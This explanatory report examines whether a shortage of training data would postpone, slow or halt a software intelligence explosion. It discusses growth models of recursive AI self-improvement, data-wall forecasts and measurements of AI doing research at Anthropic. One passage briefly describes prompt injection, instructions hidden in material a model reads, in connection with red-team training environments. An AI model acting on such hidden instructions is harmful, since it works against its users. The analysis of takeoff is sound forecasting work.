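# Whether a data wall limits takeoff speed or only delays human-level AI

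## What the data wall and takeoff speed are

The data wall is the point at which suitable human-made training data no longer grows fast enough to sustain the current pace of progress in artificial intelligence. Developers built today's language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, largely from text that people had written over several decades for other reasons. They have enlarged their training sets much faster than people write new text. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, not counting the time it takes to reach human level.

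How a data shortage affects takeoff depends on when it occurs. If a company runs short of data while its AI systems still need human researchers to choose experiments and interpret results, the shortage delays the day when AI can do the research alone, perhaps by years, but progress after that day may be just as fast as it would have been anyway. If the shortage occurs later, when AI systems are already designing their own successors, it doesn't change when that process starts but might slow or even stall it. A government trying to prepare would have more warning in the first case and more time to respond once takeoff had begun in the second.

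### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next piece of text in a vast collection, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after every error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about 0.8 of an English word.

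Post-training then turns this broadly informed but unpolished model into something useful. Part of it is further imitation, using a smaller set of good examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored well. Sometimes people supply the scores. In maths and programming, a computer can score attempts by checking the answer or running the code, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because the model writes the attempts itself, reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way of scoring them, but no solutions to copy.

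Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons*, "Pretraining consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks." A task has a world to act in, an intent, tools, and a grader that judges the result. Programming has a head start because software engineers already save these in the form of old code, bug reports and automatic tests, but most of this record is unusable. SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, was built from a little over 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 public projects. Only 11,407 met basic requirements such as a linked problem report and a test, and about 80% of those would no longer run properly, which left 2,294 tasks. When OpenAI later hired 93 developers to check 1,699 of them, the developers flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other faults. Hall concludes that the work "looks less like curation and more like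 manufacturing".

### Why bigger models need more text

Pretraining a larger model takes more computation, which developers have bought in large amounts, but it also takes more text, because a large model soon has little left to learn from a small amount. The computation in a training run, C, is roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best split of a given amount of computation between model size and text is about 20 tokens for each parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, or D = √(20C/6). At this ratio, text has to grow with the square root of computation, so a hundred times the computation requires ten times the text.

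Developers who run short of text can train a model on the same text more than once. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, write that the gains typically fade after four passes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that once repetition stops helping, only new text lowers the model's error, and that larger models gain less from further computation on old text. Developers can also build a bigger model without adding text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that this is worth up to a further factor of 100 in balanced scaling before progress levels off.

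### How much text there is

The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, and their co-authors. They started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, at around four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

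Much of that is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without much loss in model performance, then adjusted for training on the usable part several times. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The training sets of notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest with published sizes held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The stock of web text grows by 0 to 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected that demand would catch up with supply between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median, at a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Many developers train on more text than they would under Hoffmann's rule, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run afterwards. At five times the recommended ratio,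 the projected date is a year earlier. Hiring writers would hardly help, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

In the group's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (November 2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, most likely around 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could beat collections of books and scientific papers as training material, which multiplied the stock of high-quality text by about five. Work on training repeatedly on the same text multiplied it again, by two to five. The expected date therefore moved by about four years in less than two years, and hardly any of that change came from people writing more. The size of the stock depends a good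 deal on what developers know how to do with it. The group never treated the date as the end of progress, and in 2022 they gave only a 20% chance that lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI by 2040.

### What has happened since

Pretraining became less rewarding earlier than the forecast would suggest. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and many observers found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed in August, and OpenAI very likely used less computation to train it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new reinforcement learning techniques. Developers had been using about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, the new techniques made tripling post-training computation at least as useful as tripling pretraining computation. By a rough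 estimate, they let a developer cut pretraining computation tenfold and keep the same performance.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built its flagship models for 18 months on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains in that time came from post-training. Anthropic, xAI and Google still got significant improvements from larger pretraining runs over the same period, which is evidence against the view that text had already run out.

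A simpler explanation for the pause is a shortage of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes estimates by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that the next big step, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, would have used at least 200,000 of them for months. By the square-root rule, a run of that size needs about 58 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of the effective stock, so there was enough text overall, though the best text may have been scarce.

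Synthetic data, which is training data that AI models produce, has made up for some of the shortage of human text. Yu and Xiong tested one form of it on small models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, using a tenth of the text that Hoffmann's rule recommends. A second model rewrote the text as paraphrases or as questions and answers, and was rewarded in training for staying faithful to the source and favouring material the first model had not yet learned. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition. The two larger models did better than models trained on the same quantity of fresh human text. Commercial models are much bigger, so the size of the gain may not carry over, but the experiment suggests that repetition leaves much of the value of existing text unused.

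In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also write that recent advances in maths and coding have come from synthetic data and from models learning by checking their own attempts. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, think developers may use these methods to get round a shortage of high-quality data "relatively smoothly". The constraint is now partly the supply of training tasks, which developers have to build, rather than the supply of documents.

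### Timelines, takeoff and parity

Timelines are forecasters' estimates of when AI will reach a given level. The most important level here is the ability to automate AI research, because that could start a feedback loop. A forecaster may expect AI to reach it in 2040 and surpass human ability within months, which means long timelines and a fast takeoff. Another may have short timelines but expect a slow takeoff, with AI reaching that level in 2028 and then improving gradually for a decade.

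In the software-only loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, code and training data behind AI, and the improved systems do the next round of research, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. If each step of progress comes faster than the last, the loop becomes a software intelligence explosion. Whether progress speeds up this way depends on the returns to research, meaning how much more efficient AI software becomes as research effort grows.

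Measuring a takeoff requires deciding when it starts. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, proposes a milestone called AI-human parity. An AI company reaches it when it would make about the same research progress with its AI systems and no human researchers as it would with its human researchers and no AI from after 2020.

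Parity here refers to total output, so the AI systems need not match people skill by skill. Davidson expects them to be far more numerous and faster than human researchers, but to need much more data to learn something new. Because their strengths differ, people and AI together should achieve much more than either alone, perhaps ten times what people achieve by themselves. He therefore starts timing at parity, which is roughly when software progress begins to speed up noticeably.

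No company is known to have reached that point. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. The 2024 forecast also gives 2028 as the median year in which public text would run out. Both dates are uncertain, and nobody can say with confidence which event would come first.

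### Three kinds of shortage and three phases

Davidson, using a breakdown he credits to Herbie Bradley, distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of the data a company might lack. A company short of quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming tasks of the same difficulty. Quality is how well the data demonstrates a skill already in the training set. Adding expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems would raise it, and so would removing bad examples. Coverage is lacking when the data leaves out a skill entirely. For example, a model may have seen thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of someone building one, or it may have no data on running the machines in a factory.

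Davidson also divides the future into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up much as they have been until AI matches humans at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre, in which AI gets better at AI research very quickly but may lag well behind at unrelated work. In the third, AI spreads through the economy and learns thousands of particular jobs from data about each of them. Any of the three kinds of shortage could in principle delay any of these phases.

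The forecasts of Villalobos and colleagues address only the quantity of public text in the first phase. Davidson thinks limits on quantity and quality are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. He also sees a possible gap in coverage. Code is abundant, but there is much less data showing good research taste, the judgement scientists use to decide which experiments are worth running, so a company could be short of that data even if it had all the text it could use.

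## Three effects of a shortage: a later start, a slower course, or an end to acceleration

A shortage of data can delay a takeoff, slow it down or stop it from accelerating. The effect depends on where the shortage enters a growth model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research turns into new technology. People who study the software-only loop have kept the form of his model but replaced its human researchers with AI systems.

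### The growth model and its threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows how to run its AI on half the computation, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest discoveries come first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three papers and finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the endless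 series fits into eight months.

In both versions, research gets harder and the workforce doubles each time. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the last, and slows down if it takes more.

The general version replaces papers with a software level, A, and a research effort, E:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software gets better. λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, since some duplicate each other's work. Once AI does all the research, and each gain in efficiency lets the company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so if λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves.

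Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. An r of 2 means that software doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles. Progress in a fully automated loop accelerates if r is above 1, fades if r is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the improvement of AI software with the growth in the number of people publishing research on it. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are much wider, with one running from 0.38 to 2.71. Only one of the three intervals, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

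λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the subfields, so each doubling of software would take about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to halve the computation needed to train a model of given ability. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

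The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips or data. Its estimates come from years when developers were adding both very quickly, and some of the progress credited to software may have depended on that growth, for instance because certain algorithms only help in large training runs. With chips fixed, r could therefore be lower. It could also be higher, since most estimates omit improvements made after pretraining.

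Another weakness of the model is its assumption that enough poor researchers can always replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computation produces on tasks AI can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Each has its own returns, and both returns must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. A vast number of AI researchers would still be stuck on the tasks none of them could do, and a few AI researchers able to do every task could not do all the work.

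Tadepalli puts the returns on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In his simulations the loop becomes explosive 49% of the time, and efficiency is the weaker side in 80% of them. His model has no term for data, but his figures suggest that a shortage would matter most if it made efficiency gains harder to find, because cutting the returns on efficiency by only 7% would stop the acceleration. If companies instead lacked examples of some research skills, that would mainly reduce the returns on capability, which would have to fall by about 70% to have the same effect.

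### How strong the loop is now

These estimates of r assume that AI already does all the research, or extrapolate towards that point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop as it stands, while people still do much of the work. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in chips or human researchers, and calculate the answer by multiplying three quantities:

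- the returns to research;
- how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. They use 1 for the returns to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability. This figure depends on their measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A value of 6.5 means that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index.

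They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, the response of research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

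The observed productivity gain is about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies of AI assistance for programmers didn't clearly show any benefit. By the end, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. They also expect the gain per point to rise, as it has before. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

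The threshold is uncertain. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list go as high as tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. If the highest estimate is right and research effort still only tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% observed.

A shortage of data would raise the threshold instead. In the model, capability depends on data as well as on algorithms and training computation, so a shortage could make capability respond less to better algorithms. If the shortage halved the figure of 6.5, the next point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 31%.

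### A worked example

Suppose a company has automated its research and doubles its software level in four months. Each further doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the last, but the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so it takes 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 times as long. The doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, which add up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months. This corresponds to an r of about 1.5, well inside the range of estimates. Software will reach physical limits at some point, so no real company would complete infinitely many doublings, but the first ten would make its software about a thousand times better in 18 months.

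The table compares this with three ways in which a data shortage might affect it.

| Effect of the shortage | Months per doubling | Whole series | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3.2, 2.56 … | 20 months | 18 months |
| Start postponed by two years | 4, 3.2, 2.56 …, after the wait | 20 months | 18 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 6, 4.8, 3.84 … | 30 months | 27 months |
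| Better software adds fewer researchers | 4, 5, 6.25 … | no limit | 133 months |

A postponed start leaves the series itself unchanged, provided that nothing else changes during the wait.

With a constant handicap of 1.5, the series takes 30 months instead of 20, but each doubling still takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Davidson gives an example in his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks. He supposes that, without a bottleneck, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a bottleneck, he suggests, these stages might take six months and one and a half months. The whole process would then take 50% longer, but the second stage would still take a quarter as long as the first.

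Davidson expects this pattern because he thinks the same difficulty would affect every stage. Once AI has passed the best data people can provide, it has to make better data for itself. That makes each later improvement harder than it would otherwise have been by about the same amount, so the difficulty of one relative to the next hardly changes. He counts this as a single slowdown, and would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the explosion take more than twice as long.

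In the last row of the table, the shortage reduces how much research the company gets out of each improvement. Each doubling still takes 1.6 times as much research as the previous one, but because the AI lacks data on the newest methods, each doubling multiplies the effective workforce by only 1.28. Every doubling therefore takes 1.6 ÷ 1.28 = 1.25 times as long as the one before. The first doubling takes four months, the same as with no shortage, but the tenth takes about 30 months.

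Progress can be very fast for a while even if it is no longer accelerating. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They liken this to the yearly improvement of today's most advanced systems, including gains from hardware, except that it would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

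### When fixed data only slows the loop, and when it stops it

Whether a shortage is a constant or a growing handicap depends on how algorithms and data combine to produce capability. The following calculations illustrate this with formulas chosen for simplicity.

Suppose first that capability is a product of powers, C = A^a × D^d, where A is the software level and D is the amount of useful data. If D is fixed, D^d is a constant, so having less data lowers capability by the same factor at every software level, and doubling A still multiplies C by 2^a. If research effort is proportional to capability and d is one half, a company with 2.25 times less data than it would otherwise have had works 1.5 times more slowly at every step (√2.25 = 1.5), which is the constant handicap in the table.

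The result is different if algorithms and data are strong complements, meaning that neither can make up for a lack of the other. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for something similar: a training process made of two necessary parts, of which AI improves only one. With data in place of the part that doesn't improve, it becomes

C = 1/(1/A + 1/D)

C can't rise above D, however good the algorithms become. The elasticity of capability to software, the percentage change in capability from a 1% improvement in software, is D/(A + D). It is close to 1 when software is poor and data plentiful, 0.5 when A equals D, and 0.1 when A is nine times D. At that point a 10% improvement in algorithms raises capability by only about 1%.

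In the worked example, each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the last, so the workforce has to grow at least 1.6-fold per doubling to keep up. That requires an elasticity above about 0.68, because 2^0.68 is about 1.6. With this formula, acceleration ends when A reaches slightly less than half of D, long before data becomes the main limit on capability.

Suppose the company starts with A at a tenth of D and never gets any more data. If the first doubling takes four months, the next six take about 3.5, 3.3, 3.4, 3.9, 5.0 and 7.1 months. The company speeds up, levels off and then slows, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. It is ahead of the company that takes 1.5 times as long over everything through its first five doublings, but it has fallen behind by the sixth and never catches up. Comparing the two companies' speeds in the first year would therefore give the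 wrong prediction of which one ends up ahead.

Researchers disagree about whether computing power imposes a similar limit. Extra AI researchers may be no substitute for experiments on large models, or for new data. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a standard formula with moderately strong complementarity implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If data and algorithms combine in a similar way, a company's progress could accelerate greatly and still level off at a fixed maximum speed.

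Better algorithms can also make data go further, so that a shortage becomes a constant handicap instead of a growing one. If an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result also halves the data needed, the data term in the formula becomes 1/(A × D). Capability is then proportional to A again, and a fixed stock of data only lowers it by a constant factor. Even if data use improves more slowly than this, the loop in the worked example continues to accelerate as long as each doubling of software makes the data go at least 1.6 times as far.

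Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Ho and others have argued that most algorithmic progress so far has let models learn more from the same data, which would mean that data isn't a lasting bottleneck. Other researchers think that a lack of high-quality data could hold back capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that better algorithms will keep improving capability about as much as they do now, because capability has risen steadily with computation over many orders of magnitude.

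That record is weak evidence about a data wall, however, because developers were also enlarging their training sets over much of the same period. It shows how capability responds when computation and data grow together. The experiments with repeated text hold data fixed, and their results are less encouraging. But they test additional computation, and a new algorithm might get much more out of the same text than additional computation does.

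The supply of data could also grow. Cunningham and colleagues include a wider loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, which funds and generates more data. They expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Data that AI makes for itself inside a data centre could arrive much sooner. If useful data (D) grew as fast as software (A), the elasticity of capability to the two combined would stay at 1, and the workforce would double as before.

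### Delays that don't shrink

Some delays last a fixed time however capable the AI is. A robot has to carry out an experiment before it can record the result, and a patient has to respond to a drug before anyone can learn whether it worked. If every doubling in the worked example took one month longer, the doublings would take 5, 4.2, 3.56 months and so on, and ten of them would take 28 months, almost the same as with the constant handicap of 1.5. But no doubling could take less than a month, so progress would speed up until it approached one doubling a month and then continue at about that pace.

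Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time, matters more than the size of the improvement per cycle. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many improvements fit into a given period, and capability can't go to infinity in finite time. Models like the one above reach infinity only because they treat the loop as continuous. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, and expects growth to speed up as machines take over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and later flatten as AI approaches some ceiling.

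He includes training data among the possible ceilings. Existing data contains little information about many domains, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words, so even a very intelligent system might lack the data to learn certain skills. If AI research required one of those skills, the loop could stall well below the limits of what computers can do.

A fixed delay matters more as the steps in the loop get shorter. One extra month lengthens a four-month step by a quarter but doubles the length of a one-month step. Davidson's conclusion that the loop would keep accelerating therefore depends on the time needed to make new data falling roughly as fast as the time needed for everything else in the loop.

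The effect of any particular bottleneck depends on whether the lack of data lengthens each step of AI research by the same percentage or by a larger percentage each time. A single comparison between a company with plenty of data and one without can't show which. Researchers would need to compare at least two successive steps, ideally with the same data at both, to see whether the next improvement in algorithms still adds as much capability as the last one did.

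## Whether data runs short before AI can automate AI research

The software-only loop can't start until AI does most of the work of AI research, and a company could run short of data before then. It might run out of public text, for which the median forecast is 2028. The stronger argument for a delay is that even a company with more text than it can use may have few examples of what its researchers do all day, such as choosing which of ten experiments to run or working out why a training run on thousands of chips has failed.

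### The argument for a delay

The argument has four steps:

1. AI research consists of many different skills, and a model needs data on each of them.
2. Nobody has recorded much of that data.
3. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at the tasks it practises but does little for other tasks.
4. Developers therefore have to build the missing data skill by skill, which takes years.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, makes a similar argument in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The skills needed for AI research include writing clean code, designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of research at once and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of the knowledge behind this work is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't write it down. For example, an engineer may suspect from the shape of a graph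 that a training run is about to fail but be unable to explain why. Other knowledge doesn't exist yet, because nobody has run the studies that would produce it. Reed concludes that even a big improvement in sample efficiency wouldn't solve the problem, since a model that learns from very few examples still needs some.

Some skills have few examples to learn from because the events involved are rare. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so even a rich company completes only a handful a year. Each run differs from the last in hardware and methods, and the people who made the key decisions may remember more about those decisions than the logs contain.

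Reed illustrates the difficulty with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He imagines every employee wearing a camera, describing the work aloud and helping the AI when it gets stuck. He suspects that developers would need months of this data to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use such unfamiliar data. He thinks frictions like these would lengthen a takeoff by several years. The example better illustrates how AI might learn manufacturing than how it might learn AI research, because the software-only loop assumes a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers also do nearly all their work on computers, where it is much easier to record than in a factory.

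Even Davidson, who expects an intelligence explosion, thinks data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. He writes in his Forethought essay that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to carry over only weakly to other tasks. If that doesn't change, developers may have to construct data for most parts of the research workflow, either by recording researchers' screens or by building environments that together cover the full range of research tasks. He thinks the delay would be long only if reinforcement learning keeps generalising badly as developers scale it up and the specialised data is also hard to collect.

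### How the worry moved from text to tasks

In 2024 the debate was mostly about text. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays predicting that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He warned that developers were running out of internet text, which made his forecast less certain, but he expected them to find a way round the problem. He compared pretraining to skimming a maths textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages slowly, talks them over with friends and tries practice problems until the ideas make sense. He also cited AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself.

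About three months later, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, which learned partly by practising on problems. So Aschenbrenner was largely right about the supply of text. But this kind of practice works best where somebody can supply problems and check the answers. Maths and programming have plenty of problems with checkable answers, while choosing a research direction has hardly any.

### The price of expert data

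AI developers already pay people to make data they lack. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's Project Mercury had hired more than a hundred former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Davidson also cites Scale AI, a data-labelling company that used to rely on crowds of online workers and now recruits experts with professional credentials, and Mechanize, a start-up that turns real software systems into difficult reinforcement learning environments.

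Surge AI, one of the largest data suppliers, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, Reuters reported in 2025. Mercor, another of the largest, said in October 2025 that it was paying its experts over $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Transformer estimates that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, up steeply over two years, compared with tens of billions on computing. AI companies also make data themselves. By some guesses this takes about a fifth of their computing power, which would be worth billions of dollars a year at each company.

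Davidson told Transformer, "The market economy will find a way." Peter McIntyre is less sure. He runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, and he says the main constraint on making them is human expertise. One of his company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The tasks have to come from red teamers, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warns that developers who scale up too quickly will "just produce slop". His company sells these environments, so he has some interest in their being hard to make, but a shortage of experts would also explain why bankers can charge $150 an hour.

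The spending figures are a poor guide to AI research, though. A banker's spreadsheet won't teach a model to design an experiment, and many of the people who could teach it that already work at the AI companies. Teaching it mainly takes their time, which payments to Mercor or Surge don't include.

### Why AI companies may have enough data

Companies have what Chan and colleagues call "unmatched data" on their own workflows, which would include code changes and reviewers' comments on them, the settings and results of past experiments, and messages in which researchers argued about what to try next. Researchers who now work through AI agents add to this record without meaning to. When an engineer asks an agent to find a bug, rejects its first idea and suggests another, the session contains an example of judgement that would have left no trace five years ago.

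Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test made from such sessions. The company searched its researchers' work with Claude between January and March for points where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and found 129. It then showed various models the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. A developer could also train a model on these examples.

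AI companies want their models to work on the companies' own research, so, as Davidson points out, they can also study what goes wrong there and write demonstrations, tests and scoring rules to fix it. He is describing the intelligence explosion, but his point applies at least as well before it, while a company still employs all its human experts. A company trying to automate law or medicine would first have to find a cooperative law firm or hospital.

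Many results in AI research are easy to check automatically, which reduces the need for human examples. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback can be slow, noisy or expensive. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it rewrite a small training program to run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The model didn't need a human example of a 52-fold speedup, because its program could be scored by timing it and running the checks.

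Automatic checks work less well as experiments get bigger, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. They also test only whether a change worked, not whether the research question was worth asking.

The last reply is that AI can reach parity with human researchers without being good at everything, since parity is measured by total research output. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in twenty of an AI system's. The AI then has to run four times as many experiments for each success. It can think of them and write the code with almost no human time, but the extra experiments use more computation. If the AI also cut the computation each experiment needs to a quarter, it would get as many successes as the researcher from the same amount of computation.

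This reply fails if AI can't do some necessary task at all, because parity compares people with AI systems working alone. Anthropic makes a more modest claim. It says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small fraction of the work, and each of them would steer far more research than before. That would speed up progress considerably, but the company would still need those people.

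### How much research AI already does

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On the most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded, so the increase may be more reliable than the 76% figure.

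Code is the best-recorded part of the job, and AI writing a high share of it is weak evidence about the rest. In April, Anthropic published an experiment that tested more of the job by giving a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size commercial models.

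The broadest measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this kind of measurement that autumn, along with measurements of the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His calculation assumes that the remaining 74% of the work is like the first 26%. Critics and supporters of the data argument disagree about this assumption, because companies naturally start by automating work for which they have good data or quick checks.

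Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Earlier METR research had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

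### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks working inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

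It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

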